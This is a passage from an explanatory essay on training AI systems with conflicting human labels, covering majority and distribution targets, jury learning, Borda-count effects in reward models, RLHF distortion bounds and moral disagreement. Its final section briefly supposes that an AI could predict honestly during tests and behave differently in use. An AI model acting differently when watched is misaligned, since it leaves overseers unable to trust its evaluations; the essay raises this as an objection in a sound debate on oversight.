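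Ambiguity is also hard to separate from differences in values, because clarifying an instruction can mean taking a side. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, includes a DICES conversation in which a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it. Raters may differ over whether this is considerate or dismissive. A rule that dismissive responses are unsafe would settle some of these cases, but whoever wrote it would have to decide that chatbots owe people some warmth.

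Experts can also disagree consistently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated mental-health responses from AI systems on a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how they handled boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. Carelessness could not produce such a regular pattern. A model trained on the average of the two scores, 3, would learn a standard that neither expert holds.

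### What a model could predict

Developers with conflicting labels have at least four possible targets. Each is a well-defined prediction task once the developers have chosen the question and who answers it, but each also leaves them with a decision that they cannot settle by collecting more labels.

| Target | What the model predicts | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The most common answer in a pool of raters | Who belongs in the pool, and whether a bare majority is enough |
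| Distribution of labels | The share of the pool that would give each answer | Who belongs in the pool, and what share justifies action |
| A named person or group | That person's answer, or the group's combined answer | Whose answer counts, and how a group combines its members' answers |
| A chosen jury | The combined answer of a specified mix of people | Who sits on the jury, and how it reaches a verdict |

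When raters disagree, developers usually use the *majority label*. They may also give more weight to annotators they consider reliable, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes. If the disagreement is about values and "reliable" means "usually agrees with the others", this weighting further reduces the minority's influence.

Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES objected to some responses that the majority called safe. They suggest adding these groups' rules to the majority's, so that the model flags anything that any group considers harmful. Any one group could then block a response that all the others consider safe, so users who think the chatbot already refuses too much would be worse off.

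Predicting the *distribution* preserves the size of the minority. Suppose 60% of raters would call a response unsafe. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of q, its average log loss over their votes is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.6, so with enough conversations, a model can learn the split even if each conversation has only one vote from a random rater.

However, the share of raters who object, 60%, is not necessarily the probability that the response is harmful. Developers can weigh this share against how bad each error would be, as in the pneumonia example, only if raters are giving evidence about a fact. If raters disagree about values, developers need some other reason to choose 30%, 50% or 70% as the threshold for blocking a response.

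The distribution also does not identify who objects. A model of a *named person* does, and developers can test it on that person's held-out labels. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) predicts individuals from their past ratings rather than their demographics, because of concerns about using demographic data to predict behaviour. The low agreement within DICES groups suggests another reason to use past ratings.

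Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against confusing aims such as matching a population's spread of answers, adapting to a specified perspective, and presenting a range of reasonable views. Success at one does not establish success at another. For example, a model may correctly predict that 40% of people object to a response without being able to explain why they object.

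### Juries of predicted raters

In 2022, Gordon, Patel and colleagues, in *Jury Learning*, proposed making the choice of raters explicit. Their system classifies online comments in four steps:

1. A developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian jurors.
2. The system randomly picks real annotators from the training data who fit this description.
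3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new comment and averages their ratings.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the median result.

The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse its decision.

The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced the scale to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. The system's predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one score for everybody.

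Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries. In these juries, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the dataset's default, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times the default. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new classifications were better. Gordon and colleagues present the choice of jury as a normative decision that developers should make openly. In one of their scenarios, the members of a news site agree to reserve four of twelve jury seats for people from the group that an article is about. The members could not determine from toxicity ratings, however many they collected, whether four seats is too few or too many.

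### Recent experiments on training with disagreement

Several experiments in 2026 tested how best to train on conflicting labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used images that many people had classified. They compared training on the observed share of votes for each label with training on individual votes, one at a time. The two methods have the same expected objective and did equally well with the full distribution of votes, but training on individual votes worked better when there were only a few votes per image.

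*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also studied images. Models trained on vote shares matched the spread of human answers more closely than majority-trained models on images where people disagreed, and usually did about as well on the rest. But a blurred picture of a digit still has a correct label, so we can learn little about how to handle conflicting values from better predictions of human uncertainty about such pictures.

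*What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026) is closer to the DICES problem. It tested models that detect sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on vote shares matched the annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. They treated more comments as contested than the annotators did, and were not much better than a simple word-frequency model at identifying which ones were contested. Asking large language models to predict the vote count did not solve the problem. A distribution may therefore be a well-defined target that models trained with current methods do not reproduce accurately.

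### When most people choose the less beneficial reply

Even a perfect prediction of the distribution may not identify the best output. Suppose a chatbot can give everyone reply A or reply B. For 60% of people, A is better by one unit of benefit. For the other 40%, B is better by five units. If each person's less preferred reply counts as zero, the average benefits are

- A: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- B: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

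A model that predicts the majority label picks A, although B provides more than three times as much benefit on average. No single prediction can match more than 60% of the individual labels, because 60% of people prefer A and the rest prefer B. A model that predicts the distribution correctly outputs a 60–40 split, but that split would be the same if the minority preferred B by only half a unit, in which case the average benefit would be 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B.

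The labels alone therefore do not determine which reply has the higher average benefit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that if people always choose the reply they prefer, no deterministic method that learns only from pairwise comparisons can always rank replies by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

Average benefit may not be the right standard either. It assumes that one person's unit of benefit is worth the same as another's, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone has to choose between the two standards, since the labels don't determine which one to use.

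### Fitting one score to everyone

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons in effect applies a voting rule, the *Borda count*. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another reply. If annotators compare random pairs, the data are unlimited and the model can assign any score to any reply, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula ranks replies in order of their Borda counts.

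A Borda count depends on which other replies are in the comparison. Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With only A and B, A would win. Adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, makes B the winner. Developers can therefore change the result by choosing which replies to compare, without changing anyone's preferences.

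Annotators can also change the result. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people may have a reason to misreport their preferences whenever developers train a reward model this way.

The main condition for the Borda ranking to match the ranking by average benefit is that people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every reply. This is plausible if annotators have the same preferences and make random mistakes. The condition fails when one reply matters enormously to a few people. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to give that information a low score, though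 it could determine whether some students can afford college.

Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each reply, which reveals where people or standards conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Using the low end of each range instead of a single score reduced this to 13.4%, but also reduced accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. Under this method, a reply scores badly if it does badly by either standard, which is a cautious way to settle the conflict but not the only one.

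### How much average benefit preference training can lose

Real choices are partly random, which gives a learner some information about how strongly people feel. In the 60–40 example, suppose people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their benefits as the scores. Those who prefer A by one unit pick it 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by five pick it 99% of the time. B then wins about 56% of comparisons, so the labels favour the reply with the higher average benefit. But the choice probability levels off near 100%, so a preference of 50 units looks almost the same as one of five. If the groups were 70% and 30%, A would win 51% of comparisons, although B would have the higher average benefit (1.5, against 0.7 for A).

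Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this can get. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst case, over all possible populations, of

best achievable average benefit / average benefit of the learned policy

A distortion of 5 means that the policy might provide only a fifth of the possible benefit. The assumptions are that each person's benefits lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own benefits multiplied by β. The larger β is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. With β = 10, someone who values one reply 0.3 more than another picks it 95% of the time.

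If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible replies. For β = 10 this is about 5.

To see why, suppose 4.8% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. When A is compared with another reply, the minority nearly always picks A, and the majority picks the other reply only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel out, so every reply wins half of its comparisons with any other. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other replies, even though its average benefit is 0.048 and theirs is 0.0095 each.

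How close a method comes to this limit depends on how it uses the comparisons. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible distortion. Standard RLHF does worse. If the policy can move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the limit (about 25 for β = 10), and for large β it is at least about β.

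If developers restrict how far the policy can move, as they usually do, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which replies to compare. In the exponential case, most comparisons involve a reply that the policy can almost never give, and the reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the ones that matter. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when annotators compare replies sampled from the initial policy.

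These worst cases show that a large loss of benefit is possible even with perfect prediction of people's comparisons, but they don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

### Giving different people different replies

Some of the conflict disappears if a chatbot can give different users different replies. In the 60–40 example, giving everyone their preferred reply provides an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which is more than giving everyone A or everyone B.

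*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the distortion guarantee to many groups at once. The method needs only one comparison per person, and the groups may overlap, so a user can be both a student and a parent. With unlimited data, each group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, stays within the same bound. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If the members of a group share a favourite reply and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

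In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with personalisation, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, personalisation cannot improve the bound for the whole population. It is also less suitable for safety than for coffee, because someone who thinks a chatbot should never help to harass people will not be satisfied if it refuses only their own requests.

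### Three ways to handle moral disagreement

When the same rule applies to everyone, developers need a way to settle the disagreement. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) compares three approaches, which would use the ratings of the lynching conversation differently.

Developers could apply a moral theory or principle, which requires no labels. For example, they might decide that a chatbot must never make light of racial violence, and block any response that does, however many raters accept it. But people also disagree about moral theories. Developers could look for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or would accept if they did not know their own place in society. However, people who agree on a general principle may still disagree about a particular case, and about what people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

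One option is to *find a compromise*, as we usually do when preferences conflict. If one person wants to ski and another to snorkel, neither is mistaken, and they need a fair way to plan the holiday. Developers would treat the 61 and 35 ratings as preferences that deserve some influence on the outcome. They might hold a vote, or warn users before showing the response. A vote gives each rater the same influence, whether or not they have thought carefully.

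Developers can treat disagreement between raters as evidence about a fact, as they might if one person thought the cinema was open and another thought it was closed. They would then ask which raters are more likely to be right. They might give more weight to people who know the history of lynching, and they would have no reason to respect an opinion they knew to be false.

Robinson argues that the choice between these approaches is best framed in terms of moral risk. A moral theory might be false, a fair compromise might endorse something wrong, and evidence from a prejudiced population might be misleading.

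### Can a prediction replace a committee?

Another response to inconsistent and conflicting labels is to ask people to deliberate. A group could discuss hard cases with expert advice and help from AI, propose rules, see how an AI would apply them, and then revise the rules. The group's decisions would probably be more carefully considered than a rater's first reaction.

Some alignment researchers think an advanced AI could predict what a committee would decide about each proposal and use that as its feedback, without the committee meeting. A committee is a physical system, so an AI that is good enough at predicting physical systems could do this, and if its predictions were accurate, the meeting would add nothing. They also argue that a committee that exists only inside the AI's decision procedure may be harder to manipulate than a real one.

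Their opponents ask how anyone would know that the prediction is accurate. People would have to compare it with real decisions and keep checking as values change. An AI could also predict honestly during tests and behave differently in use. The opponents accept that people might need to be involved less often if the predictions proved reliable, but not that human involvement could end.

Testing would be slow. The forum's engineers needed 299 messages to test a single filter, and an equally strict test would take more than a year of work if a committee spent a full day on each case. The cases would also have to resemble the ones the AI will face later, and the most important of those may be unlike anything a committee has considered. There may also be no single answer to predict, because different committees could decide differently. If 60% of the possible committees would approve a proposal,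 and the AI does not know which one would meet, it can be right at most 60% of the time.

Accuracy is enough if the committee only provides evidence, but it may also have authority, like Coyne's "mini-legislature" of annotators. An opinion poll that predicts an election perfectly still doesn't give the winner the right to govern. People accept a result partly because they could take part, try to persuade others and remove those who decide badly. A predicted committee gives them none of these opportunities, and neither does a predicted jury, whose members never learn that a model's predictions were counted as their votes.
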